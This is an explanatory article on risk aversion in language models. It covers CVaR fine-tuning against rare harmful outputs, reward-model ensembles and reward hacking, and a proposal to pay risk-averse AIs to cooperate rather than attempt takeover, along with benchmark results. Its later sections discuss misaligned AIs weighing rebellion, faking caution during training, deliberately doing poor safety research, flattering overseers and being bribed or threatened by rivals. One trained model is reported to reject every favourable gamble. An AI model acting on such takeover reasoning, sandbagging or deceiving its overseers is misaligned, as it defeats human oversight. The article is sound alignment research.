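The researchers then raised one of the game's forced bets from 10 chips to 200 while each player still started with 1,000. Five models entered fewer hands, but Gemini hardly changed. Most models also became more cautious when they alone started with fewer chips. Their behaviour therefore depended on how many chips they had relative to the bets, which a choice list with a fixed gamble does not test.

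Entering many hands, which Rong and colleagues interpret as a taste for risk, can also be good strategy. Against opponents who often fold, a player who only wants to maximise expected chips should enter more hands. GPT-5.4 won 31% of all hands at the mixed tables, compared with 8% for Gemini. To measure the models' attitudes to risk, researchers would need to know how a player maximising expected chips would act against the same opponents.

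## Fine-tuning language models against rare bad outputs

A language model can have a good average score and still give a terrible answer now and then. Suppose a reward model scores 100 answers from each of two chatbots:

| | 95 ordinary answers | 5 worst answers | Average | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 7.1 each | 5.1 each | 7 | 5.1 |
| Chatbot B | 8 each | −12 each | 7 | −12 |

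Training that maximises the average score treats the two as equally good. The average over the worst 5% of answers separates them.

Safe RLHF, a 2023 method, uses one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, and maximises helpfulness while keeping expected harm below a set level. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* that a limit on expected harm gives no guarantee about rare, severe outputs. If harm is the negative of the scores above, chatbots A and B have the same expected harm, so they both pass or both fail.

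Ordinary training also has few chances to correct rare failures. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer once in a thousand times, a batch of 128 answers contains one only about 12% of the time. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) trains a separate sampler to produce low-scoring answers more often, so the model gets more updates from them.

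### Training on the lowest-scoring answers

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) adds CVaR to learning from human feedback. In each round, the model completes 128 prompts, a fixed reward model scores the completions, and only the lowest-scoring ones are used to update the model.

A model trained only on its failures from the start would have few successes to learn from. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore begin with a model already fine-tuned on positive text and use the whole batch for the first 30 rounds. The share of the batch they use then shrinks steadily until 95% of the way through training, when it reaches the target risk level τ (α in their notation). For film reviews, τ was 0.4, so the number of answers used fell from 128 to 52. For comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, τ was 0.2 and the number fell to 26. Averaged over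 the whole run, the updates used about 73% of the answers for film reviews and 62% for Wikipedia comments, so training was much less selective than the values of τ suggest.

The ranking covers the whole batch, which mixes easy and hard prompts. Suppose half the answers are to an easy prompt and score 2 or 4 with equal chance, while the other half are to a hard prompt and score −4 or −2. The worst half of the batch is then all the answers to the hard prompt. Training raises the average score on that prompt and ignores the easy one, so it prioritizes hard prompts without being risk-averse on either. To target bad luck, it would have to select the lower-scoring answers to each prompt, the 2s and the −4s.

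The update also differs from the true gradient of CVaR in that it makes some of the selected answers more likely, whereas the true gradient makes every answer below the cut-off less likely. This happens because Chaudhary and colleagues run standard PPO on the selected answers and rescale the weights to average zero.

The tests had the model complete film reviews positively and continue online text without toxicity. The table compares the method with ordinary training, using one run per task. "Hard prompts" are those whose own text scored worst. Perplexity measures how improbable a fixed set of good texts is under the model, so lower is better.

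| Task and model | Training | Average score | Score on hard prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-J | ordinary | 1.01 | −1.51 | 22.1 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J | risk-averse | 1.24 | −1.11 | 23.0 |
| Toxicity, GPT-2 | ordinary | 4.29 | 2.44 | 147.3 |
| Toxicity, GPT-2 | risk-averse | 4.58 | 2.83 | 155.2 |

With three runs per method, GPT-2's score on hard prompts also rose for Wikipedia comments, from 1.69 to 2.06.

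The average score also rose, which is odd because a method that neglects good answers should not beat ordinary training at maximising the average unless ordinary training stopped well short of its best. In a further test on film reviews, lowering τ from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average from 1.57 to 1.76, but also raised perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6. Selecting the worst answers may therefore work partly by moving the model further from its starting point. Comparing models at equal distance from that point would show how much of the gain comes from risk aversion. The tests also measured performance on hard prompts rather than the frequency of rare bad answers to ordinary ones.

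### Making the risk level an input

A medical chatbot may need more caution than a writing assistant. With Chaudhary and colleagues' method, a developer has to train a separate model for each level. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train one model that takes τ as an input, so a user can change it without retraining. The objective is

maximise E[CVaR_τ(G(x, Y; τ))],

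where the expectation is over prompts x and risk levels τ. Y is an answer that the model gives to x at level τ, and G is its reward minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. CVaR here covers many possible answers to the same prompt, so this objective does target bad luck in sampling.

To calculate it, Liu and colleagues use the same formula that lets an agent with accumulated reward maximise CVaR by measuring shortfalls below a target z. A small network predicts z for each prompt and risk level. Training raises z if fewer than a share τ of the answers fall below it, and lowers z if more do. Apart from a small term for the drift penalty, each answer then gets the weight

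z − (1/τ) × max(z − G, 0).

With z = 5 and τ = 0.2, answers that score 6 and 9 both get a weight of 5, while an answer that scores 4 gets 0 and one that scores 1 gets −15. Improving an answer that is already above the target therefore brings no benefit, whereas pass@k training has the opposite emphasis.

The risk level, τ, changes the model's weights directly. Liu and colleagues freeze the original network and add five sets of small adjustments to its attention layers. Another small network turns τ into five proportions that add up to one, and the model applies the adjustments in those proportions. This adds about 1% to the size of Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model, and 8% to the training time. Writing the risk level into the prompt worked less well, even with training.

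The researchers trained at risk levels of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, using 32 answers per prompt. They then tested the levels in between by sampling 64 answers per prompt and averaging the scores of the worst share. The table gives results for Pythia-70M on a test of harmful answers, where higher scores mean less harm.

| Model | Worst 20% | Worst 40% | Worst 60% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
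| Untrained | −2.83 | −2.66 | −2.60 | −2.38 |
| Untrained, with risk level in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.17 | 1.46 | 1.63 |
| Chaudhary and colleagues' method, τ = 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Chaudhary and colleagues' method, τ = 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| Chaudhary and colleagues' method, separate model for each level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| Liu and colleagues' single adjustable model | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |

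The adjustable model did about as well as four models trained separately for the four test levels. But the model trained only at τ = 0.1 was never more than 0.06 behind the adjustable one, and results varied between runs by about 0.2. On this measure, a developer could train one very cautious model and do almost as well. The difference was larger when a language model judged the outputs. At τ = 0.2, the best fixed-level model won only 41.5% of its comparisons with the adjustable one. The adjustable model had a clearer lead on film reviews. Over the worst 80% of completions, its average probability of positive sentiment was 0.90, against 0.79 for the model trained at τ = 0.1, though these results varied more between runs.

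Another test shows that the setting changes the model's behaviour. Liu and colleagues varied the input τ but always measured the worst 20% of answers. The harm score fell from 8.55 at τ = 0.16 to 7.85 at 0.26, 7.12 at 0.34 and 6.12 at 0.46. When someone asked how to make poison to kill their boss, a larger model refused at all four levels tested on it, but at τ = 0.8 it added that any attempt to make a lethal poison should be supervised by a licensed professional.

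Liu and colleagues prove that the shortfall from the best possible CVaR at an untrained level is at most ε + 2Lh, where ε is the largest shortfall at the trained levels, h is the widest gap between neighbouring trained levels, and L limits how fast CVaR can change with τ. The bound applies only within the trained range. In this case, going outside the range lowered the score only slightly. A model trained at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 scored 9.01 at 0.8, compared with 9.19 for the standard version.

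The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were similar, with scores from 8.68 to 9.44. This model has more than a hundred times as many parameters as Pythia-70M, yet the two had nearly the same scores before and after training. The harm score therefore seems to miss much of the difference in quality between them.

### Few samples and misjudged answers

At τ = 0.1, only about three of the 32 answers to a prompt fall below the target, so the model learns from a small, noisy sample. Liu and colleagues' bound on the squared error of an update is proportional to 1/τ², so lowering the smallest τ used in training from 0.5 to 0.1 makes the bound 25 times as large.

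The set of worst answers also changes during training. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) notes that the cut-off for these answers depends on the model. When the model corrects its worst answers, others fall below the cut-off.

Risk levels (τ) of 0.1 to 0.4 give limited protection against very rare failures. CVaR multiplies the weight of an answer in the tail by at most 1/τ, so at τ = 0.4 a failure that occurs once in a thousand answers counts 2.5 times as much as in the plain average. At τ = 0.001 it would count a thousand times as much, but a sample of 32 answers would include such a failure only 3% of the time.

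Training on the worst answers also amplifies the reward model's errors. Suppose the reward model gives very low scores to 2% of the language model's answers because they quote offensive words for a harmless reason. These answers make up one fifth of the worst 10%, so training on only that 10% gives them ten times their usual weight. The opposite error is more dangerous, because a harmful answer that gets a high score is never among the worst 10%, and training on those answers does nothing to prevent it.

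### Comparing the whole range of harm

Chittepu and colleagues pool the answers to all prompts and compare the model's harm scores with a reference model's at every percentile, rather than relying on a single tail average. Ideally, the new model would do no more harm than the reference model at any percentile, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. Training requires the average reduction in harm across percentiles to reach a set minimum. A developer can weight the worst percentiles more heavily, and CVaR is a special case of this weighting.

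However, the training formula counts only the percentiles where the new model does less harm than the reference model. Suppose the reference model always has a harm score of 2. A model that always scores 1 gets an average reduction of 1. A model that scores 0 in 95% of cases and 50 in the rest gets 1.9, because the formula counts its much worse tail as no reduction instead of an increase. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that a high value does not prove dominance. Putting all the weight on the worst 5% would rank the first model higher.

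In their experiments, the method produced less harmful answers than Safe RLHF, including on a separate benchmark of harmful requests, and helpfulness remained competitive.

### When the reward model may be wrong

CVaR over sampled answers guards against the language model's randomness but assumes each score is correct. A developer may also want to be cautious about a single answer because its score could be wrong. The usual approach is to train several reward models and lower an answer's score when they disagree.

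Suppose five reward models all give answer X a score of 5, while four give answer Y a score of 9 and the fifth gives it −6. Y has the higher mean, 6, and a method that uses the mean as the reward will prefer it, even if that method is averse to random bad outputs. Taking the lowest of the five scores favours X. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that both rules are limits of one formula:

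cautious score = −β ln E[exp(−r/β)]

The expectation is over the reward models' scores r. This is the certainty equivalent for exponential utility with risk aversion 1/β. A third common rule, the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, is its usual approximation, which is exact if the scores follow a normal distribution. For answer Y, the results are:

| β | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
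|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | −4.4 | −16.5 |

The variance rule gives a value that is far too low at β = 1, as it did for path R under strong risk aversion. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it for small ensembles because the exact formula is sensitive to outliers. But five models also estimate the variance poorly, with a typical error of about 71%.

They suggest setting β to the weight of the drift penalty but acknowledge that the two need not be equal. With the weight of 0.05 used in Liu and colleagues' experiments, the rule would subtract ten times the variance. The work is purely theoretical, so it does not show whether this would be too cautious in practice.

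In earlier experiments described by Hahami and colleagues, Coste and colleagues used ensembles to reduce reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in its reward model. Taking the ensemble's minimum reward and penalizing variance both reduced it. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles help, but that taking the minimum can do worse than taking the mean if the ensemble is small or its members make similar mistakes.

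Any rule based on disagreement between reward models can miss mistakes that the models share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, divide each reward model's error into a part that all the models share and a part of its own. Averaging the models' scores shrinks only the individual part, and disagreement reveals only that part. If every reward model overrates long answers, they will agree about a long, bad answer, and a penalty for disagreement won't lower its score.

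If the shared and individual errors each have a variance of 1, the average of five models has an error variance of 1.2, and adding more similar models cannot bring it below 1. Optimisation makes the remaining error worse by selecting overrated answers. Under Afrin and Shihab's assumptions, the highest-scoring of K answers is overestimated on average by at most √(2v ln K), where v is the error variance, leaving aside any error that is the same for all answers to a prompt. With five reward models, this limit is 2.6 for 16 answers and 4.1 for 1,024. With unlimited reward models, it would only fall to 2.4 and 3.7.

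Other forms of caution can backfire. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studied reasoning models that are trained first on a fixed dataset and then on their own new answers. Keeping a model closer to its starting point in the first stage made reward hacking worse in the second. The researchers link this to answers unlike those the reward models were trained on.

Afrin and Shihab prove that the reward models' scores alone cannot reveal an error shared by all the models, because the scores would be the same if the answers really were that good. Detecting such an error requires more than one outside measure of quality, since random noise in a single outside judge's scores looks exactly like a shared error. They propose using two outside measures with independent errors, such as an automatic check and a separate judge.

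## Training agents to be risk-averse about resources

Fine-tuning on a model's worst answers makes it cautious about the scores those answers get. Some safety researchers instead want AIs to be cautious about money, computing power and other resources that help with almost any goal. They worry about what a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, would do if it had a real chance of escaping human control. In the research organisation Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AIs to have diminishing marginal utility in resources, so that even a misaligned AI would rather accept a modest payment than gamble on taking over.

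### A modest payment against a vast prize

Their basic example is a choice between a sure $40 and an even chance of $100 or nothing. The gamble is worth $50 on average, so a risk-neutral agent takes it. For an agent with exponential utility and α = 0.01 per dollar,

E[exp(−0.01X)] = 0.5 × e⁻¹ + 0.5 × 1 = 0.684,

and the certainty equivalent is −100 × ln 0.684, or about $38. This agent takes the $40, but it would choose the gamble over a sure $37.

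The agent's caution depends heavily on the size of the prize:

| Even chance of nothing or | Average | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $5 | $4.88 |
| $100 | $50 | $38 |
| $1,000 | $500 | $69 |
| $1 billion | $500 million | $69 |

The agent is almost risk-neutral when the prize is small. When the prize is huge, its choices depend only on the chance of winning. A 50% chance of a prize, with nothing otherwise, is never worth more than about $69 to the agent, however large the prize.

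Thornley and MacAskill apply the same utility curve to AI rebellion. Suppose a misaligned AI thinks it has a 50% chance of seizing all the world's resources if it rebels, and will otherwise end up with nothing. Its developers offer to pay it to cooperate, and it thinks there is a 51% chance they will keep their word. If the AI is risk-neutral, they would have to offer it 98% of the world's resources, which would defeat the purpose. If its utility is instead 1 − exp(−0.01w) for wealth w, rebellion has an expected utility of at most 0.5, however much the AI would seize, and an offer of about $394 has slightly more. If the AI discounts later payments by 10% a year, the developers could instead offer about 10 cents a day.

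Let p be the probability that the AI gets paid for cooperating and q the probability that a rebellion succeeds. For an unlimited prize, the payment must exceed

(1/α) ln[p/(p − q)].

| Chance of payment | Chance of successful rebellion | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50% | $393 |
| 60% | 50% | $179 |
| 90% | 50% | $81 |
| 99% | 90% | $240 |
| 90% | 90% or more | no payment is enough |

The argument therefore works only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than successful rebellion. It doesn't depend on a precise α. At α = 0.000001, the AI is nearly risk-neutral about a gamble worth $1,000, but it would still prefer an offer of $3.94 million to a 50% chance of everything. That is about $1,000 a day, which Thornley and MacAskill think a highly capable AI's work would easily cover.

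If α is too high, the AI behaves badly in another way. Suppose it can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. At α = 0.01 it cooperates, but at α = 0.1 it steals, because $10 already gives it 63% of the highest possible utility.

### Why exponential utility

Many utility curves flatten out as wealth grows, but not all have an upper limit. With power utility and an exponent of 0.72, the gamble on $100 is also worth about $38. An AI with that utility would demand about 97% of the world's resources to give up its 50% chance of taking over, only slightly less than a risk-neutral AI would.

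Under exponential utility, existing wealth and unrelated gambles also don't affect a choice, so an AI that has saved its wages is no more willing to rebel than a poor one. Rabin objected that expected utility theory can imply absurd caution at large stakes, but the designers want that caution here.

A third advantage of exponential utility is that an agent that rejects each of several independent gambles also rejects the whole set. An agent with power utility may decline a single gamble but accept a hundred like it. It could therefore reason its way towards risk neutrality by considering all its future choices together, or those of all the copies of itself that face the same choice.

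These advantages come with an extreme aversion to losses. At α = 0.01, the agent would turn down an almost certain gain of any size to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of losing $2,000. Thornley and MacAskill warn against combining this utility function with a goal such as maximising human welfare, because the AI might disobey any instruction that slightly raised the risk of a disaster. They think it fits better with the goal of following instructions within set limits.

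The choices that Mikaelson and colleagues measured at different stakes don't fit this curve, so developers would have to train it in.

### Rewarding the right choice

A developer can check an AI's choice between stated gambles with just a calculation, whereas it can be hard to check whether an AI has followed its instructions, for instance if it has written a million lines of code. Under exponential utility, the correct choice doesn't depend on existing wealth, so the developer doesn't need to know how much the AI thinks it owns or expects to earn.

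Thornley and MacAskill propose offering AIs gambles for real money during training, rewarding the choice with the highest expected utility and letting the AI spend what it wins. They prefer money to points because an AI might learn to be cautious about points while remaining risk-neutral about whatever else it wants. Because money can buy almost anything, they conjecture that caution about money would also limit how the AI pursues its other goals.

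Small stakes make such training affordable but also less informative. At α = 0.01, a 50% chance of $10 is worth only 12 cents less than its expected value of $5, so a model can answer nearly every question at that scale correctly just by calculating expected values.

Their second method works within ordinary reinforcement learning and reverses Bowling and colleagues' reward for each change in utility. The developer keeps the existing rewards and pays the AI so that its utility changes by β times each reward r. If the AI has already received A dollars, then without discounting the payment is

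−(1/α) ln(1 − βr exp(αA)).

With α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, an AI that earns three rewards of 1 receives $10.54, then $11.78, then $13.35. The payments rise because each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. The total of $35.67 has a utility of 0.3, which is β times the return of 3. Ten such rewards would require an infinite payment, so the developer must cap the rewards and keep β small.

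Expected utility now increases with expected return, so training an agent to maximize one also trains it to maximize the other, even when the odds are unknown. But the payments don't change the rewards, so an agent that ignores the money and cares only about reward would do equally well. This training therefore permits risk aversion about money but doesn't require it.

The method also doesn't affect risk attitudes if the return has only two possible values, as with a plain right-or-wrong reward. Thornley and MacAskill reply that length penalties and other adjustments usually create more than two values, and that developers could let the AI bet on its own success.

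### From $100 to astronomical stakes

Nobody can safely train an AI on real opportunities to take over the world, so caution learned from small gambles has to carry over to enormous ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the RiskAverseOOD benchmark. The training questions had prizes of up to $100. The test questions went up to prizes so large that the model had to treat the dollar figures as amounts of resources far beyond today's economy. In these questions, a "Cooperate" option offers a higher chance of a smaller gain, and a "Rebel" option offers a lower chance of a much larger one.

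The main experiments tested four ways of changing the choices of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) gives the details of the first three. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated 1,000 worked answers that calculated expected utility at α = 0.01. Tie training replaced 300 of these with questions whose best options had exactly equal utility. Preference optimisation used 600 pairs of answers to make the risk-averse answer in each pair more likely relative to the risk-neutral one. The fourth method, activation steering, adds a direction to the model's internal activations while it answers.

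| Method | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70% |
| Tie training | 70% |
| Preference optimisation | 52% |
| Activation steering | 39% |

The effect appeared in four other models, including ones from the Gemma and Llama families. Zhang and colleagues conclude that caution can carry over across 98 orders of magnitude, but not yet reliably enough to serve as a failsafe. If a model chooses safely 70% of the time, it has only a 17% chance of passing up all of five independent opportunities to rebel.

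The model may also have learned a simpler rule than a utility curve, such as picking the option with the lower chance of a loss. In one question that Dhoot and colleagues reproduce, the first option has an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing $70,000. The second has a 78% chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22% chance of the same loss. The second is worth about $680,000 on average and the first only about $14,000, but an exponential agent at α = 0.01 takes the first because the loss is less likely. A model following the simpler rule would make the same choice. That might be enough for safety, since Thornley and MacAskill ask only for a general tendency to prefer likelier, smaller payments.

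Zhang and colleagues also trained a reward model to score written reasoning. It ranked risk-averse reasoning above risk-neutral or excessively risk-averse alternatives in 99.6% of pairs. This is easier than choosing well, because the reward model only compares two finished answers, and guessing would be right half the time. A model that makes the choice has to produce the reasoning itself. Still, the result suggests that developers could use such a reward model to supply the training signal.

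### Describing a risk-averse character

Dhoot and colleagues, including Thornley, who was also in Zhang's group, tried to teach a general disposition instead of answers to one kind of question. They wrote a "constitution", a list of first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control". Under other statements, α is 0.01 unless a developer specifies another value, and the AI should still accept clearly good bets. They tested twelve versions, which differed in wording, number of worked examples and whether they listed points on the utility curve.

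They then used on-policy distillation to make each model behave as though it had read the constitution:

1. The student, which does not see the constitution, writes four answers to each of 32 prompts.
2. The teacher, an unchanged copy of the same model that does see the constitution, calculates the probability of every token in those answers.
3. Training makes a token less likely if the student gave it a higher probability than the teacher did, and more likely if the student gave it a lower one.
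4. The process repeats for 500 steps with new answers.

The prompts described everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for a better-paid but less secure one. None used RiskAverseOOD's format, a menu of gambles with stated odds. For comparison, the researchers also trained the models on the benchmark's own low-stakes menus with the three earlier methods. The table shows how often each model chose the safe option on menus with medium, high and astronomical stakes.

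| Model | Before training | Best of the three menu-trained methods | Best of twelve constitutions, distilled | Same constitution in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.3% | 69.1% | 53.7% | 84.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 9.7% | 65.6% | 85.6% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.7% | 43.3% | 39.3% | 85.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.8% | 88.6% | 90.5% | 87.8% |

All four models could follow the constitution when given it, but distillation worked much better on the Gemma models. On Gemma-4-31B, results ranged from 45% to 90.5% across twelve constitutions, so reporting only the best one overstates how well the method usually works. Constitutions that described what the AI is like averaged 80% on that model, while those that gave instructions for certain situations averaged 57%. The amount of training mattered most, and the Gemma models hardly changed over the first two million tokens.

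Dhoot and colleagues then changed the format of the questions. The model had to make its choice inside a longer document or through a software command, interpret odds given in words such as "likely", or divide a budget between a gamble and a safe option. In a separate test for over-caution, they offered the model favourable gambles that an agent with α = 0.01 should accept.

| Model | Before training | Best menu-trained method | Character training | Favourable gambles accepted after character training |
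|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.3% | 56.5% | 89.5% | 96.9% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 47.2% | 85.0% | 77.2% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28.1% | 49.6% | 95.0% | 98.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.6% | 82.9% | 75.0% | 0% |

The models rank in almost the reverse of their order on the menu test. The Qwen models did far better here, perhaps because the menu test told them to return only the chosen label and this one let them write out a calculation. Gemma-4-31B, the top scorer on menus, rejected every favourable gamble and put nothing into the gamble on any budget question, typically answering in two tokens. It seems to have learned to avoid gambles altogether, although it accepted all the favourable ones when it had the constitution in its prompt. A high rate of safe choices is therefore poor evidence of the intended attitude unless the test also includes gambles worth taking.

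As a side effect, character training made all four models more likely to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. To see how much of this came from the constitution's content, the researchers also trained each model on the character of someone who looks after a small-town mineral collection.

| Model | Prefers immediate reward: before | After risk-averse training (average of twelve) | After training on the mineral collection |
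|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55% | 68% | 63% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 25% | 43% | 28% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 33% | 72% | 53% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7% | 26% | 6% |

On the Qwen models, about half or more of the increase also appeared with the unrelated character, so that part may come from distillation itself. On the Gemma models, nearly all of the increase depended on the risk-averse content. General knowledge scores barely changed on any model.

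### Paying for work that is hard to check

Impatience could matter because Thornley and MacAskill's plan relies on delayed payment for some of the most important work. A misaligned AI might deliberately do poor safety research, since good research would make it less likely to take over. Nobody can pay more for good research until they can tell it from bad research. In the online discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, the safety researcher Alex Mallen objected that bribery can only buy work as good as the buyer can measure.

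The researcher Steven Byrnes gave an example in which an AI can rebel, give flattering safety advice that people will accept but that won't work, or give honest advice that they may reject. If the AI gets $500 whenever they accept its plan, flattery is certain to earn the money. A strong desire for the $500 then discourages honest advice as well as rebellion.

Thornley replied that the payment should not depend on whether people accept the plan. The AI would get $500 for following instructions and not being caught doing anything suspicious, plus a later bonus if people survive and come to approve of its work. Honest advice would then earn at least as much as flattery. The delay need not cost much. If the AI discounts later payments by 10% a year, the $394 offer would have to rise to $633 if paid after five years. Even at 50% a year, it would be about $3,000.

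However, a large regular payment weakens the incentive from the bonus. At α = 0.01, a sure $500 has a utility of 0.993, so no bonus can add more than 0.007. If honest work raised the AI's risk of losing the $500 by one percentage point, the AI would give up any bonus to avoid that risk. A smaller regular payment would give the bonus more influence but would do less to discourage rebellion. Thornley and MacAskill rightly note that the AI may still work hard for a small gain in utility if effort doesn't lower its utility. But the small gain does limit how much risk the AI will take to earn the bonus.

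Mallen also doubted that such an AI could run a company or negotiate a slowdown in AI development, since both require risking large amounts of resources. The reply is that the AI would be risk-averse only about its own resources. Investment firms design bonuses so that cautious traders take suitable risks with the firm's money, and developers could do the same for AIs.

### Delay, rival offers and trust

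An AI that declines to rebel today might be waiting for better odds. One commenter suggested that risk-neutral AIs might be safer than risk-averse ones, because they would make early attempts that mostly fail and would alert everyone to the danger. Thornley answered that an AI would only try if it had a real chance of success, perhaps over 1%, and that deals could expose misalignment without that risk. For example, people could give an AI $100, tell it to donate the money to a particular charity, and see whether it spent the money on something else.

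The commenter broadly agreed that risk-averse AIs would be preferable, but thought a failed takeover would be far more convincing than an AI that accepts a deal. Developers might also refuse to deploy models that accept deals, and retrain until they get one that declines, which could select for more dangerous motives.

Thornley and MacAskill accept that payment won't restrain an AI that is almost certain of success. At α = 0.01, an AI with a secure income worth $800 would rebel only if it thought its chance of success was above 99.97%, but a sufficiently powerful AI might think so. They hope that earlier, weaker AIs will have helped to solve the alignment problem before any AI is that powerful. The proposal's value therefore depends on how well people use the extra time it would give them.

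If a small payment can buy an AI's cooperation, a rival could try to buy it too. An exponential agent cares much more about whether it will be paid than about how much, which protects against rivals who make large promises. For example, it would choose a 51% chance of $394 from its developers over a 50% chance of the whole universe from an outsider. Thornley and MacAskill expect developers to be more credible than outsiders, whose offers might be tests or might never be honoured. But a rival that the AI trusted more than its developers could buy its cooperation cheaply. If the AI were 60% confident that an outsider would pay, the outsider would need to offer only about $180.

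Threats pose a related problem, because the AI is so averse to losses. Wei Dai, another participant, imagined a foreign adversary telling the AI that unless it secretly helped, it would lose everything in an attack on its data centres. Thornley thought refusing would probably still be the AI's safest option, but said the question needed more analysis.

Every version of the plan depends on the AI believing its developers, who control most of what it sees and regularly invent scenarios to test it. An AI that has received many fake offers has good reason to doubt a real one. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying AIs consistently, reserving a communication channel for honest offers, and setting up a charitable trust with a legal duty to fulfil reasonable requests from AIs. Because the payments are small, developers could make them repeatedly and build up a record of keeping their promises. A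 promise to pay after AI has transformed society would be harder to believe.

### Imagined gambles and real ones

In RiskAverseOOD, the model has to imagine that it is an artificial agent with a bank account. The model gains and loses nothing, so its answers may show only that it can describe what a risk-averse agent would do. There is some reason to suspect this, because when Kocielnik and colleagues changed models' answers to risk questionnaires, the models' behaviour in gambling games did not change. Dhoot and colleagues' software commands are closer to action, but the stakes are still imaginary.

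A capable AI with ambitious goals might also pretend to be cautious during training to keep those goals. Thornley and MacAskill think this is less likely when training for risk aversion than for full alignment, because an AI can accept a deal even if it wants the wrong things, and because risk aversion may be quick to learn. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4o began to make and report risk-averse choices after a single pass over 32 examples. But fast learning helps only if the AI becomes risk-averse before it can fake risk aversion, and if later training doesn't remove the risk aversion it learned.

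Training with real payments would partly address this doubt. Thornley and MacAskill suggest that developers could train on prizes below $1,000 and test on real prizes of up to $100,000. There would still be a large gap between the biggest test and an actual opportunity to take over.

### Matching the user's attitude

An AI that invests someone's savings or books their travel takes risks with the user's resources. Hayley Clatterbuck, Clinton Castro and Arvo Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, ask how developers could match such agents to the risk attitudes of their users, and what limits they should set. A retiree living on savings and a young person with a secure salary may want an agent to choose differently from the same options, so no single α would suit both.

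This aim can conflict with training an AI to be cautious about its own resources. Dhoot and colleagues address the problem in their constitution by instructing the AI to follow the user's preferences, including a preference for maximising expected value, when it acts with the user's money. The benchmark, however, counts the cautious choice as correct even when the money belongs to a user. Gemma-4-31B made that choice 21% of the time before training, 26% after training on its best constitution and 81% after tie training. Tie training therefore generalised better by the benchmark's standard, but it made the model worse for a user who wants the highest average return. The instruction was less effective on Gemma-4-12B, where the best constitution raised the rate of cautious choices from 23% to 57%.

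Developers could instead make the agent's attitude to risk adjustable. The constitution treats α as a setting, and Liu and colleagues built a model that lets users change its level of caution without retraining. Liu and colleagues also describe Prompt Risk Control, a 2024 method by Zollo and colleagues that leaves the model unchanged and selects prompts using statistical upper limits on the average loss or CVaR. But these last two methods control the risk of bad answers, and a user who dislikes offensive text may still be willing to take risks with money.

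To use any such setting, the agent first has to find out what the user wants. As with the choice list for models, it can learn little from one hypothetical choice. Suppose a user values an even chance of $100 at $38. If their utility is exponential, they would accept $69 in place of an even chance of $10,000, but if it is a power function, they would want about $3,800. Like a model, the user may also choose differently in imaginary gambles than they would with real money.

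Matching an agent's attitude to risk perfectly to its user's can still be a bad idea if other people share the losses. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that agents matched to reckless users could endanger others, and that it may be unclear who is responsible when an agent's gamble causes harm. For example, a trader might want an agent to stake a firm's entire capital on one bet, but the firm's employees and creditors would also lose if the bet failed.
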